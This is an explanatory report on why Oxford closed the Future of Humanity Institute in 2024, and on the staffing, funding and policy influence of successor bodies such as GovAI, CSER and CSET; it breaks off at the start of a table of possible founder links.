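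Even when donors offered money, Oxford's rules could make it hard to accept. During the first wave of Covid-19, Jan Kulveit of FHI led a project that forecast the pandemic. He wanted to expand it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which might have given warning of a second wave, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. The university would have struggled to accept the grant, partly because some of the money would have gone to outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. FHI's administrators had a joke unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. That was how many it had taken to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

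Tanya Singh, a senior member of FHI's operations staff who sometimes worked 22-hour days, left in June 2022. The faculty sent a part-time administrator to cover a fraction of her hours. That year, FHI also lost the ability to update its website. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, heard about the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who came to tell him he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

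### Trouble on both sides

The institute was an awkward fit for a philosophy faculty. According to Ough, it grew larger than the faculty, and most of its staff were not philosophers. Niel Bowerman, its assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued heavily cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Sandberg writes that FHI found it almost impossible to hire senior people from other disciplines. The faculty also expected conventional academic careers, which sometimes stopped FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups.

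FHI also annoyed the faculty. Its staff used Gmail when they were supposed to use Outlook, and travelled without filling in risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. These were small matters, but they made work for the administrators whose cooperation FHI needed.

Sandberg admits to three larger failures:

- FHI did not put enough effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty.
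- It made serious mistakes in its communications with other parts of the university, several times, because it misjudged how people would take what it wrote.
- It kept its informal structure too long as it grew, and only partly succeeded in replacing it.

Sandberg does not say which of these mattered most. They are still some of the best evidence against a purely one-sided account, because he was loyal to FHI and elsewhere describes its last years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy".

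Other former staff criticized the management more harshly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former FHI administrator, wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the programme for early-career researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter to Bostrom. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership, but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with his staff and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university.

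The letter criticized the state of FHI's relations with the faculty. Cotton-Barratt shared it with FHI's staff and some of its allies, and it eventually reached the faculty, though not through him. Bostrom thinks it "set us back administratively by about a year".

An attempt to bypass the faculty also seems to have backfired. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to tell the university's vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy, and staff told Ough that Oxford did not take this well. An administration might understandably resent a donor telling it how to run one of its departments, but Open Philanthropy had made the largest gift in the faculty's history and had a legitimate interest in whether FHI could use it.

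FHI staff had partly foreseen these problems. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of his book, describes a shared document from 2019 in which staff listed threats to FHI's existence and voted on them. Many suggested some form of administrative trouble, and some specifically named a hiring freeze. Another suggestion was that too much of FHI's research would end up in private documents and have little influence outside. The former staff member who told Ough about the list thought that it, too, had ended up as a private document with little outside influence.

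### Bostrom's 1996 email

In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent in 1996, when he was 23, to a mailing list for transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve human bodies and extend life. In a discussion of offensive ways of speaking, he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and said he liked the bluntness of that sentence. He then used a racial slur to show how most people would hear the sentence. By his account, he apologized within a day of sending the email. Émile P. Torres, a former supporter turned critic of the long-term view of ethics associated with FHI, had found the email, and Bostrom published it himself after learning it was about to come out.

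In the apology, he wrote that he completely repudiated the email, that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care can lead to differences in cognitive ability, and that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise. The apology led to a second dispute. Torres and other critics saw both it and the email as signs that the movement's concern with the far future had roots in eugenics. Some people at FHI also disliked the apology, and one former staff member called it insensitive. Lifeboat Foundation's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*, a repost of the Guardian's report, quotes CEA's condemnation of his "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words". CEA had shared a building with FHI for years, so the criticism did not come only from people who already opposed FHI's work.

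Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues or doing any work for FHI. His staff asked the university about the institute's future, but it would discuss the matter only with Bostrom, as director. In August 2023 the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. He returned to work, and within a few months the faculty had decided to let the remaining contracts lapse.

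The email can't explain the freeze, which began more than two years before anyone outside the old mailing list was discussing the email. It could have affected the final decision, but Bostrom says he asked the university whether it had, and the university told him it had not. According to Ough, Oxford has not contradicted this. The suspension still did harm, because it left a weakened institute without its director for about seven months. This came soon after the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business had embarrassed the effective altruism movement. Bankman-Fried had been planning large donations to work on the long-term future, and FHI staff had been among the many visitors to his base in the Bahamas.

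### What Oxford has said

Oxford's brief public statement said that the university regularly considers the best structures for academic research and had decided, after doing so, to close FHI. It acknowledged the institute's "important contribution" to an emerging field and said it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. Ough sent the university detailed questions and received the same statement. Several FHI staff told him that relations had worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018, but the chair declined to comment. Nearly everything else publicly known about the closure therefore comes from people who worked at FHI or sympathized with it.

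Bostrom reports that the university privately gave him a more specific reason, that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. Some of FHI's own evidence supports this. Sandberg writes that the faculty had limited administrative capacity for hiring, and 308 emails could result from an overworked office as easily as from a hostile one. The explanation is weaker for late 2023, when FHI was much smaller. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with entirely new staff, and promised it would be a home for big-picture thinking about AI. Ough assumes that Oxford meant the lab to replace FHI. The lab's creation suggests that the faculty was willing to host work on the subject, but it does not disprove Oxford's account, because a new lab may need far less administration than FHI did.

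The former staff Ough interviewed all believed that the freeze and related measures were meant to stifle FHI. They experienced the measures directly, and three years of restrictions are hard to explain as an accident. But they were not in the meetings where the faculty made its decisions, and they had reason to be angry. One of them wondered whether academics had been jealous of FHI, which is only a guess. The Global Priorities Institute belonged to the same faculty, studied some of the same questions and outlasted FHI. Ough describes it as less eccentric and easier for other academics to understand. This suggests that the faculty would tolerate this sort of research when the people doing it were more like other philosophers.

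Bostrom gave a similar explanation in a statement to the Guardian, which the Oxford Times also printed, describing "a pressure to conform" and then "a death by bureaucracy". Some newspapers gave more attention to the ethical controversy. The student newspaper Cherwell headlined its report *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, though the explanations it quotes from Bostrom and Sandberg concern administration.

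In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), a personal blog post, Sandberg concludes that FHI did not fit the administrative culture around it, an explanation that does not depend on malice. He compares Oxford to a coral reef with many small holes where unusual fish can hide, and says FHI outgrew its hole and upset the neighbours by enlarging it. This fits the evidence better than a plot or a simple shortage of administrators. Relations deteriorated as FHI grew, and both the faculty's rules and FHI's neglect of university politics made the growth harder to manage. Sandberg's explanation does not show why the faculty chose to close FHI when it had already shrunk.

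To save the institute, the senior staff considered hiring a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research, and they discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges. They also held talks with the Faculty of Physics about a transfer, which some of them suspect the philosophers of sabotaging. They could have left the university, as GovAI had done, but staff were reluctant to give up their association with Oxford. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

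## What has the Centre for the Governance of AI become since independence?

At the end of 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had 40 full-time staff, about as many as the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had just before the pandemic. It spent $11.9 million that year, three times as much as in 2023. These figures come from GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Most public information about its fellowships and its influence on policy also comes from GovAI.

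Until 2024 GovAI was still a project of its fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, whose trustees kept the right to make some decisions. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, made most other decisions, with advice from a board that Allan Dafoe chaired while he worked at DeepMind. GovAI promised to follow the board's recommendations, but they were not binding.

According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the centre left Effective Ventures in 2024 and set up a tax-exempt American non-profit, which controls a British subsidiary. GovAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026) indicates that it still had this structure in July 2026.

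The advisory board became a formal board of directors. Dafoe and Ajeya Cotra left, and Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh joined Toby Ord, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Dafoe's departure ended a conflict of interest, since he worked at DeepMind while helping to oversee GovAI, but GovAI did not mention this when it thanked him. Three of the five directors, Ord, Ding and Ó hÉigeartaigh, had worked at FHI.

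FHI alumni are less dominant in management. Garfinkel and his chief of staff, Georg Arndt, came from FHI. But the director of talent, Valerie Belu, had taught politics at Oxford and the London School of Economics, and the director of operations, Abraham Rowe, came from other non-profits.

### Offices and research teams

In April 2025, a year after FHI closed, GovAI moved from Oxford to King's Cross in central London to be nearer to policymakers and other organizations and to recruit from a larger pool. It has been slower to establish itself in Washington. GovAI wrote in its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) that it hoped to hire one or two policy researchers there, but it spent comparatively little time with American policymakers in 2024. It ran its first Washington fellowship in October 2025 and planned to open an office there in 2026.

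| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at end of year | Not given | About 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Spending | Not given | $3.9m | $6.07m | $11.9m |
| Three-month fellows | 12 | 24 | 36 | 74 or 81 |
| Fellowship applications | Not given | 670 | 9,700 | 18,000 |

The staff numbers include visiting researchers on one-year posts. Spending nearly doubled in 2025, partly because of the new London office. Based on the percentages GovAI gives, facilities and equipment cost about $0.6 million in 2024 and $2.4 million in 2025, including the one-off cost of fitting out the office. Staff costs, including payments to fellows, rose from about $3.6 million to $7.1 million.

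The research team grew from 11 to 17 people in 2025, and GovAI wanted to expand it by another 25–50% in 2026. It also set up two specialist teams. The risk management team, led by Jonas Freund, studies how AI companies should set safety limits and how others could check that the companies keep to them. The threat modelling team, started by Luca Righetti and now led by John Halstead, studies how people might use AI to do serious harm and estimates how likely this is. Other researchers study American policy, the effects of AI on jobs, and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

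Righetti's 2025 report on bioterrorism shows how specific this work has become since Dafoe's 2018 agenda. AI companies test whether their systems could help someone make a biological weapon, but the scores do not measure the danger to the public. Righetti used past attacks, expert judgment and forecasting to estimate that danger from test results. He estimates that the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic in a given year might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack.

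In his model, this increase equals 12,000 more expected deaths a year, averaged over many years with no such epidemic and a few with a terrible one. Dividing 12,000 by the rise of 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the report and arrived at similar median estimates, but all of them were very uncertain. Safeguards could also make the risk much lower. The estimate is most useful for showing which assumptions matter.

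### How the fellowship works

GovAI's main training programme is a three-month, full-time fellowship. In its call for applications, *Summer Fellowship 2025*, GovAI offered fellows in London £11,000, help with travel costs, a desk and lunch on weekdays. It could also sponsor visas.

Applicants submit a written application. Those who do well take a paid work test from home, and the last stage is an interview. GovAI looks for clear and even-handed research, relevant knowledge, good judgment about which questions to study, and a serious interest in a career in AI governance. It has no strict degree requirements, though it expects most successful candidates to have done graduate study, research or related professional work.

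Fellows spend the first week or two choosing a topic. Each has a supervisor from GovAI's staff or its network of affiliates, and may write a report, a journal article or a blog post. They also attend seminars, present unfinished work and ask experts questions. They spend part of their time learning what jobs exist in the field and making contacts.

Until 2025, all fellows did research. For summer 2026, GovAI announced a trial Applied Track in London, where people with experience in work such as communications, fundraising, events or operations would do a practical project instead of conventional research. GovAI expected to host about 100 fellows in London and Washington that year.

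It is not clear exactly how many people took part in 2025. Garfinkel gives 74 in his introduction to the annual report, while the chapter on training gives 81 and calls this a 125% increase. The percentage fits 81, since there were 36 fellows in 2024. The difference does not much affect the odds of getting in, which were about one in 28 in 2023 and worse than one in 200 in 2025. (These odds are approximate, because some people apply in one year for a place in the next.)

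GovAI also runs two smaller programmes. The Research Scholar programme gives people a year at GovAI and supported 15 scholars in 2025. Some spend part of that year on loan to the British government or to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The other programme is a part-time online course on AI policy, which 16 people completed in 2025. GovAI planned a round of the course in autumn 2026 for staff of the US Congress and executive branch, and for think tank researchers.

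### Where fellows and scholars go

The table lists the destinations that GovAI has named in its last three annual reports. The years are those of the reports.

| Programme and year | Government | Think tanks and other non-profits | Companies and industry bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows, 2023 | UK AI Safety Institute | AI Now Institute, RAND | Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Fellows, 2024 | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; EU AI Office; US Department of Commerce | RAND, Future of Life Institute, French Center for AI Safety | Google DeepMind, Frontier Model Forum |
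| Fellows, 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Foundation for American Innovation, Institute for Law & AI, SafeAI Forum | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Frontier Model Forum |
| Scholars, 2023 | None named | Demos, RAND, a new organization for US–China dialogues | None named |
| Scholars, 2024 | EU AI Office | Demos | Google DeepMind |
| Scholars, 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Microsoft |

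(The UK AI Safety Institute was renamed the UK AI Security Institute.) Garfinkel also mentions the US Senate as a destination in 2025, without naming the programme. The list includes organizations that are not close to effective altruism. DeepMind appears in every year, but GovAI gives only examples of destinations and doesn't say how many people went to each.

Lennart Heim is the clearest example of how the programmes are supposed to work. He joined as a fellow with limited experience, became a research scholar and then a staff researcher, and within about two years was a leading expert on how governments can use access to computing power to regulate AI. He then left to lead a team at RAND. GovAI uses his story to promote the programme, but a talented person might have had much the same career without it.

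About 60% of GovAI's fellowship alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing, according to GovAI. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary posts or other fields, including AI safety more broadly. If the rate held for the 36 fellows of 2024, about 22 would have had such jobs a year later. GovAI does not say which years the 60% covers, how many people it could trace, or how many are still in the field after three or five years.

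The figure also doesn't show how much of this is due to the fellowship. GovAI chooses people who already want careers in AI governance, and with so many applicants it can choose those who would probably have found jobs anyway. In its first full survey of alumni, in 2024, the average respondent thought the fellowship had sped up their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. But people are poor judges of what would have happened otherwise, and they tend to rate a programme favourably if it paid them. A comparison with applicants who reached the interview and narrowly missed a place would be much better evidence. GovAI has built a database of its alumni's careers, which would provide the fellows' half of that comparison.

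### Who pays for it

GovAI's annual reports list its spending and its larger donors, but not how much each donor gave. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, publishes its grants. The table shows those grants alongside GovAI's spending from December 2021 on.

| Year | Open Philanthropy's grants | Total | Other funders GovAI named | GovAI's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 2021 | $2,537,600 | $2.5m | See text | Not given |
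| 2022 | $50,532; $19,200 | $0.07m | See text | Not given |
| 2023 | $3,000,000 | $3.0m | Waking Up Foundation, Fickel Family Foundation, an anonymous donor, small donors | $3.9m |
| 2024 | $2,500,000; $600,000; $400,000 | $3.5m | Longview Philanthropy, Waking Up Foundation, Frank Batten IV, anonymous donors | $6.07m |
| 2025 | $2,995,207; $441,613; $1,000,000; $2,800,000 | $7.2m | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy, donors on two giving websites | $11.9m |

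Most of the amounts come from Open Philanthropy's list of grants. The 2025 grants were made in February (the first two figures), May and June. Good Ventures' *GovAI — AI Governance Field-building (February 2025)* (2025) records the $441,613 grant, and Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records the $2.8 million grant, the largest single award that can be identified for that year. The other February figure covers two grants, according to Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*. For 2023, an earlier Open Philanthropy entry gives $1.5 million, half the amount in its later list.

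By July 2022, GovAI had also received more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. In 2025, Jaan Tallinn gave GovAI $756,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, including $696,000 from a matching pledge, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*.

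The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Ó hÉigeartaigh, a GovAI director, among the twelve people who evaluated applications for Tallinn in that round. This overlap shows how small the group of donors, advisers and recipients is. It is unclear whether Ó hÉigeartaigh had any say in GovAI's grant.

The share of GovAI's income that comes from funders with ties to effective altruism can only be estimated roughly. From 2023 to 2025, Open Philanthropy awarded GovAI about $13.7 million and GovAI spent about $21.9 million, so the grants equaled about 63% of its spending. Adding Tallinn's 2025 grant raises the share to about 66%. If the lower figure for the 2023 grant is right, both shares fall by about seven percentage points.

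The true share could be higher, because the estimate leaves out contributions from Longview Philanthropy and from Giving What We Can, one of the two giving websites, though both have close ties to effective altruism. It could also be lower, because some grants pay for later years. Open Philanthropy's *GovAI — General Support (November 2024)* (2024) spreads $400,000 over two years, and some of the money from mid-2025 was probably for 2026. In 2024, GovAI expected a new commitment from Open Philanthropy to cover most of its costs for the next two years. About two-thirds is therefore a reasonable estimate, and it could well be too low.

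GovAI therefore depends more on effective altruist money than FHI did in its first decade. None of the donors GovAI has named in these reports is a university, a government or an AI company. Turning down money from AI companies protects it from pressure by them, but leaves it with few other large donors if Open Philanthropy stops funding it.

GovAI has recognized this problem. In its report for 2023, it said it planned to hire a full-time fundraiser to find a wider range of donors. A year later it still planned to, and the new staff it named in the following report did not include one. Meanwhile its spending tripled, so finding other donors has become both more important and harder.

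### Who uses its research

The best-documented case of GovAI's research being used in policy is a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung of GovAI and 23 others from several organizations. *Frontier AI Regulation* argued that the most advanced AI systems were hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a system once it is in use, and the abilities spread quickly to others. The paper proposed safety standards and discussed giving regulators enforcement powers and requiring developers to have licences.

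According to GovAI, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio cited the paper in testimony to the US Senate in July 2023, and another expert cited it in the House. These citations show that the paper reached congressional witnesses within months, but not that it changed any member's mind or led to a law. GovAI also shares the credit with the other organizations.

GovAI also counts a citation in the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety. That is weaker evidence, because GovAI supported the work on the report, and Garfinkel and his colleague Sam Manning helped write the full 2025 edition.

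Janet Egan and Heim of GovAI proposed that companies renting out large amounts of computing power should have to check who their customers are, as banks do. GovAI noted that the US government was exploring such measures, but the government document it linked to dates from January 2021, about two years or more before the paper. The government may have had the idea independently, and GovAI did not claim to have inspired the policy. The research may still have helped officials work out the details.

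The centre had a more direct role in European policy. Anderljung served as a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, working on the part about systemic risk, meaning dangers from the most powerful systems. The EU's AI Act sets out companies' obligations in broad terms, and the code describes how to meet them. A vice-chair can influence the text without relying on people to read a paper. His appointment is good evidence that the EU valued his expertise, but he worked with many others, and finding out what he changed would require comparing drafts.

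In Britain, GovAI has lent staff to the government department responsible for AI and to the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced systems. GovAI and the institute have published joint research on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One template is for arguing that a system is too bad at hacking to add much risk. In November 2024 the two organizations held a conference for about 100 people on the frameworks that AI companies had promised to write, setting out which risks they consider unacceptable and how they will avoid them.

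GovAI advises some of those companies on their frameworks and has also published a rubric for grading such frameworks. Knowing what a good framework looks like can help in writing one, but doing both puts GovAI in an awkward position, because it has to be able to give a bad grade to a company that took its advice and may one day hire its fellows.

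## Which other organizations did people from the institute found?

People with posts at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) helped to start at least three organizations besides the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI): the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, the AI Objectives Institute, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. A fourth, the Cooperative AI Foundation, grew out of a paper that Allan Dafoe led while he was at FHI.

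The four organizations' links to FHI vary widely in strength. Both founders of the AI Objectives Institute held posts at FHI when they started it. CSET is by far the largest of the four, but its founding director had been an FHI research associate for only about a year, almost a decade before CSET began.

Outside AI governance, people from FHI started the Epidemic Forecasting Project; the Lighthill Risk Network, which brings scientific advice to insurers; and the blog Overcoming Bias, from which the online forum LessWrong grew. They also started research on automation and jobs that continued in another Oxford Martin School programme. Sandberg thought FHI had been very successful at producing successors, though he said many of them had different goals or were not much like FHI.

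### The two Cambridge centres

CSER began at Cambridge in 2012. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who later gave money to GovAI. Like FHI, it studies existential risk in general, including risks from AI.

CSER's founding executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, came from FHI, where he was the administrator. Sandberg gives him much of the credit for turning the plan into a working centre. He seems to have kept a role at FHI for a while, since a photograph from January 2014 shows a "Sean" in the team that worked with the insurer Amlin.

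His earlier post at FHI connects the institute to CSER's founding, but CSER's three founders decided to create the centre and might have found someone else to run it. FHI's main contribution was a director who already knew how to run a small institute on existential risk inside an old university, which very few people did in 2012.

FHI and CSER stayed close. Sandberg calls them siblings, which is more accurate than calling FHI the parent of CSER. Staff from both attended a biosecurity workshop at the German Foreign Ministry in 2014. In 2019, Shahar Avin of CSER led a session at FHI that produced Intelligence Rising, a game about how AI might develop and how governments and companies might respond.

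FHI's connection with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is weaker. The centre started work in 2016 with funding from the Leverhulme Trust, and Oxford was only a partner. Sandberg lists it among the projects that brought FHI into contact with AI engineers and policymakers, but this shows only that FHI took part.

The Leverhulme Centre is more accurately called a partnership, since none of the four kinds of link fits it well. It was never a unit of FHI, and its first funder was not one of FHI's main backers. The proposal came from Cambridge, where Ó hÉigeartaigh was running CSER, so someone could call the centre an indirect offshoot of FHI, but the same reasoning would connect almost any two organizations in a small field.

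### A foundation and a small institute

In 2020, Dafoe and several colleagues wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, about how AI systems could work with people and with each other. In a related article in *Nature*, he and five co-authors argued that researchers should think of AI as deeply social if they want it to help humanity cooperate. For example, an AI system that negotiates on someone's behalf must be able to reach agreements with other people's systems. Cooperation was a natural subject for Dafoe after his work on AI races.

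Garfinkel wrote in GovAI's report for 2021 that the paper had led to a $15 million foundation for the study of cooperative intelligence, the Cooperative AI Foundation. Its starting funds were about four times what GovAI raised for itself that year. Garfinkel did not name the donor.

If he is right, this is an unusually direct case of FHI research leading to a new organization. But Garfinkel made the claim while presenting GovAI's achievements, and a donor who commits $15 million has probably been interested in the subject for some time. FHI also did not do the work alone. Garfinkel lists a DeepMind report alongside the *Nature* article, and Dafoe took a job at DeepMind in 2021. Garfinkel does not call Dafoe a founder of the foundation, so the documented link is the paper.

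The AI Objectives Institute has the clearest link to FHI through its founders, although much less is known about how it began. Sandberg says he and Peter Eckersley started it while putting off work on a joint paper. Eckersley, who has since died, was an FHI research associate. He and Sandberg had already written a paper about the possible dangers of brain emulation, and Eckersley also co-wrote the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI.

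By November 2021 Eckersley was leading a joint meeting of the new institute and FHI. Sandberg had helped found the institute while still on FHI's staff. His only account of the founding is a half-joking photo caption that gives no date or funder. But it is first-hand evidence that both founders belonged to FHI, and he had no obvious reason to invent it.

### The $55 million think tank

CSET opened in January 2019 at Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service. Georgetown's announcement, *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, claimed it would be the country's largest centre for AI and policy. According to CSET, it had two employees a month before it opened.

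Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Security and Emerging Technology $55 million over five years, an average of $11 million a year, or about nine times FHI's annual spending in early 2017. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes the grant as large by the funder's standards, partly because a new centre needs a long commitment.

Open Philanthropy expected more calls for governments to act on AI as the technology improved. Decisions about regulation or research funding could then do a lot of good or harm, depending on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted policymakers to have well-informed advisers before those decisions came up.

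Open Philanthropy also thought that American security officials cared too much about having better technology than other countries. A country with the best AI could still have a terrible accident. Rivals could also be drawn into an arms race, or one might strike first because it feared losing its weapons. Open Philanthropy feared that a single-minded pursuit of superiority would make all of this more likely.

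FHI researchers had similar worries about AI races, but Open Philanthropy credited this argument to Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy. He had made it in *Technology Roulette*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, and Open Philanthropy had paid for work to publicize the report. The case for CSET was therefore already familiar in Washington when the centre opened.

Open Philanthropy had several doubts about its grant to CSET. It thought useful advice might be impossible while AI's risks were so poorly understood. It also worried that CSET would draw attention to AI and so encourage governments to regulate too early, which might do harm. The case for the grant depended heavily on CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

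### How strong is the link to FHI?

Matheny is the main link between CSET and FHI. He was a research associate at FHI from 2009 to 2010, according to the institute, and worked on technology forecasting and risk assessment. The institute's alumni page listed him as a research associate, separately from the research fellows, although some online biographies call him FHI's director of research.

Matheny's post at FHI was probably part-time or a loose affiliation, because research associates there often had their main job elsewhere. The other research associates on the alumni page were Peter Taylor, who had spent 25 years in the insurance market, and Guy Kahane, who was deputy director of the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. Matheny was a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, and in 2009 he joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research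 for American intelligence agencies.

Before he came to FHI, he had also worked for the World Bank, for a biosecurity centre and on national security projects for the US government. So FHI can't have been the source of his interest in security or dangerous technology, though it may have deepened his interest in existential risk.

He stayed in contact with FHI after 2010. As IARPA's director, he visited the institute to discuss biosecurity, AI safety and policies to reduce existential risk. FHI wrote at the time that it had been advising IARPA on existential risk for a while. These later conversations may have mattered more than his year as an associate, though nobody has published what came of them.

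Matheny's biographies give FHI more or less prominence depending on the audience. CSET's *Jason Matheny* mentions only that he worked at Oxford University. The speaker biography for *Government-Driven Science and Technology*, his 2016 talk at an effective altruism conference, names FHI and his work there on existential risk. Effective altruists would have recognized the institute's name, but most people in Washington probably would not.

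Open Philanthropy said it trusted Matheny because of his time at IARPA, his good reputation among defence and intelligence officials, and his concern about the risks of new technology. It also believed that he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money, citing his earlier work in global health. That interest connects him to effective altruism but not specifically to FHI, which Open Philanthropy did not mention in its explanation.

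Helen Toner, who joined CSET's founding team as director of strategy and plans, had a more recent link to FHI. Just before CSET opened, she was a research affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was then part of FHI. She lived in Beijing and studied Chinese AI, a subject central to CSET's work. But before that she had been a senior research analyst at CSET's funder, Open Philanthropy, so she was connected to it at least as closely as to FHI.

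Open Philanthropy named eight members of the founding team, including Matheny. The table shows where they had worked.

| Person | Role at CSET | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director | IARPA; FHI research associate |
| Dewey Murdick | Data science | IARPA; Department of Homeland Security |
| William Hannas | Lead analyst | CIA analyst of Chinese science |
| Helen Toner | Strategy and plans | Open Philanthropy; FHI research affiliate |
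| Tessa Baker | Operations | Business research; government consulting |
| Ben Buchanan | Faculty fellow | Scholar of cybersecurity |
| Jamie Baker | Distinguished fellow | National Security Council; military appeals judge |
| Michael Sulmeyer | Senior fellow | Pentagon; Harvard |

Judging by its founders' careers, CSET drew more on the US government than on Oxford. Of the eight founders, five had held posts in American defence, intelligence or security bodies, and two had been affiliated with FHI.

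CSET also organized itself very differently from FHI. Sandberg thought FHI worked because it tolerated eccentrics, cared little about credentials and held few planning meetings. CSET, by contrast, hired people whose credentials would impress officials. In CSET's *Helen Toner Wants to Be the People's Voice*, Toner describes an organization of about 50 people with separate teams for analysis, data, operations and external affairs.

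CSET is linked to FHI through its founder, Matheny, but there is little evidence that it exists because of FHI. Open Philanthropy wanted a security think tank, and Matheny's career in American intelligence qualified him to lead one. The stronger argument for FHI's influence is that its ideas had already shaped the people at Open Philanthropy who made the grant. This is plausible, but it would make FHI more an influence on the funder than a founder of CSET.

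### After Matheny left

In February 2021 Matheny left for a post in the White House, and that July CSET announced that Murdick, who had no listed connection with FHI, would be its new director. Open Philanthropy had said it would reconsider its support if Matheny left, but it instead increased its funding.

Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET were:

- $55 million in January 2019, to start the centre
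- $8 million in January 2021
- $38.92 million over three years in August 2021

These grants total about $102 million, five times what the same funder gave FHI. CSET reported the last grant as $42 million, which would bring the total to $105 million, and expected it to last through 2025. Either way, the funder was evidently satisfied with CSET's work and was not simply backing Matheny.

CSET has other donors, but the known sums are small. CSET (2023) planned to diversify its funding the following year. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a 12-month grant of $275,000 in October 2024. That is about 2% of Open Philanthropy's grants, which averaged about $14.6 million a year from 2019 to 2025. CSET was still recruiting in September 2026, after the period that the 2021 grant was supposed to cover, so it must have found more money.

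Sandberg concluded from FHI's experience that long-term money with few conditions is more useful than a large sum. CSET's first grants were both large and long-term, so it could choose subjects before other people recognized their importance. It credits much of its success to this freedom.

When the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) started, it found surprisingly little research on what advanced computer chips meant for national security. Its researchers published more than ten studies on the subject over the next three years. They found that China had invested heavily in making its own chips but still depended on equipment from the United States and its allies, especially photolithography machines, which use light to print circuits. They recommended that the United States work with countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to control exports, because American controls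 alone would not be enough.

According to CSET, these findings contributed to the CHIPS for America Act and to the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Matheny was one of the commissioners, which makes the report weaker evidence of CSET's influence. The claim about the law is more impressive, but it also comes from CSET, and many other people were lobbying and advising Congress on chips.

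CSET also collects large amounts of data. After three years it held records of about 240 million scholarly documents and had translated 357 documents from China and Russia, including China's five-year plan. By the end of 2023 it had 63 full-time staff and had translated 510 documents. FHI never attempted anything comparable, though Jeffrey Ding's work there on China also depended on reading Chinese documents.

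Some of CSET's work is closer to FHI's concerns. It studies how AI systems fail and how to test them, and funds technical research on making general-purpose AI reliable. In July 2023 it held a workshop with Google DeepMind on the risks of the most advanced systems. Other parts of CSET have a quite different purpose. In September 2026, for example, it was advertising for a *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead* to study how the US government, its allies and its competitors can use AI effectively.

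CSET has remained connected to FHI's former governance group through individuals. Saif Khan, who led much of CSET's work on chips, co-wrote a 2021 GovAI report on the tools that the US government could use to influence AI. CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* announced that Toner, who had also been on GovAI's board, would succeed Murdick on 2 September 2025. CSET is again led by someone with an earlier FHI affiliation, though she had been at CSET for more than six years by then.

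### Possible founder links

Seven other organizations may have founders who came from FHI, but this is unconfirmed. Evidence that a founder had worked with FHI's researchers is not enough to show that the founder came from FHI.

| Organization | Person who may provide the link |
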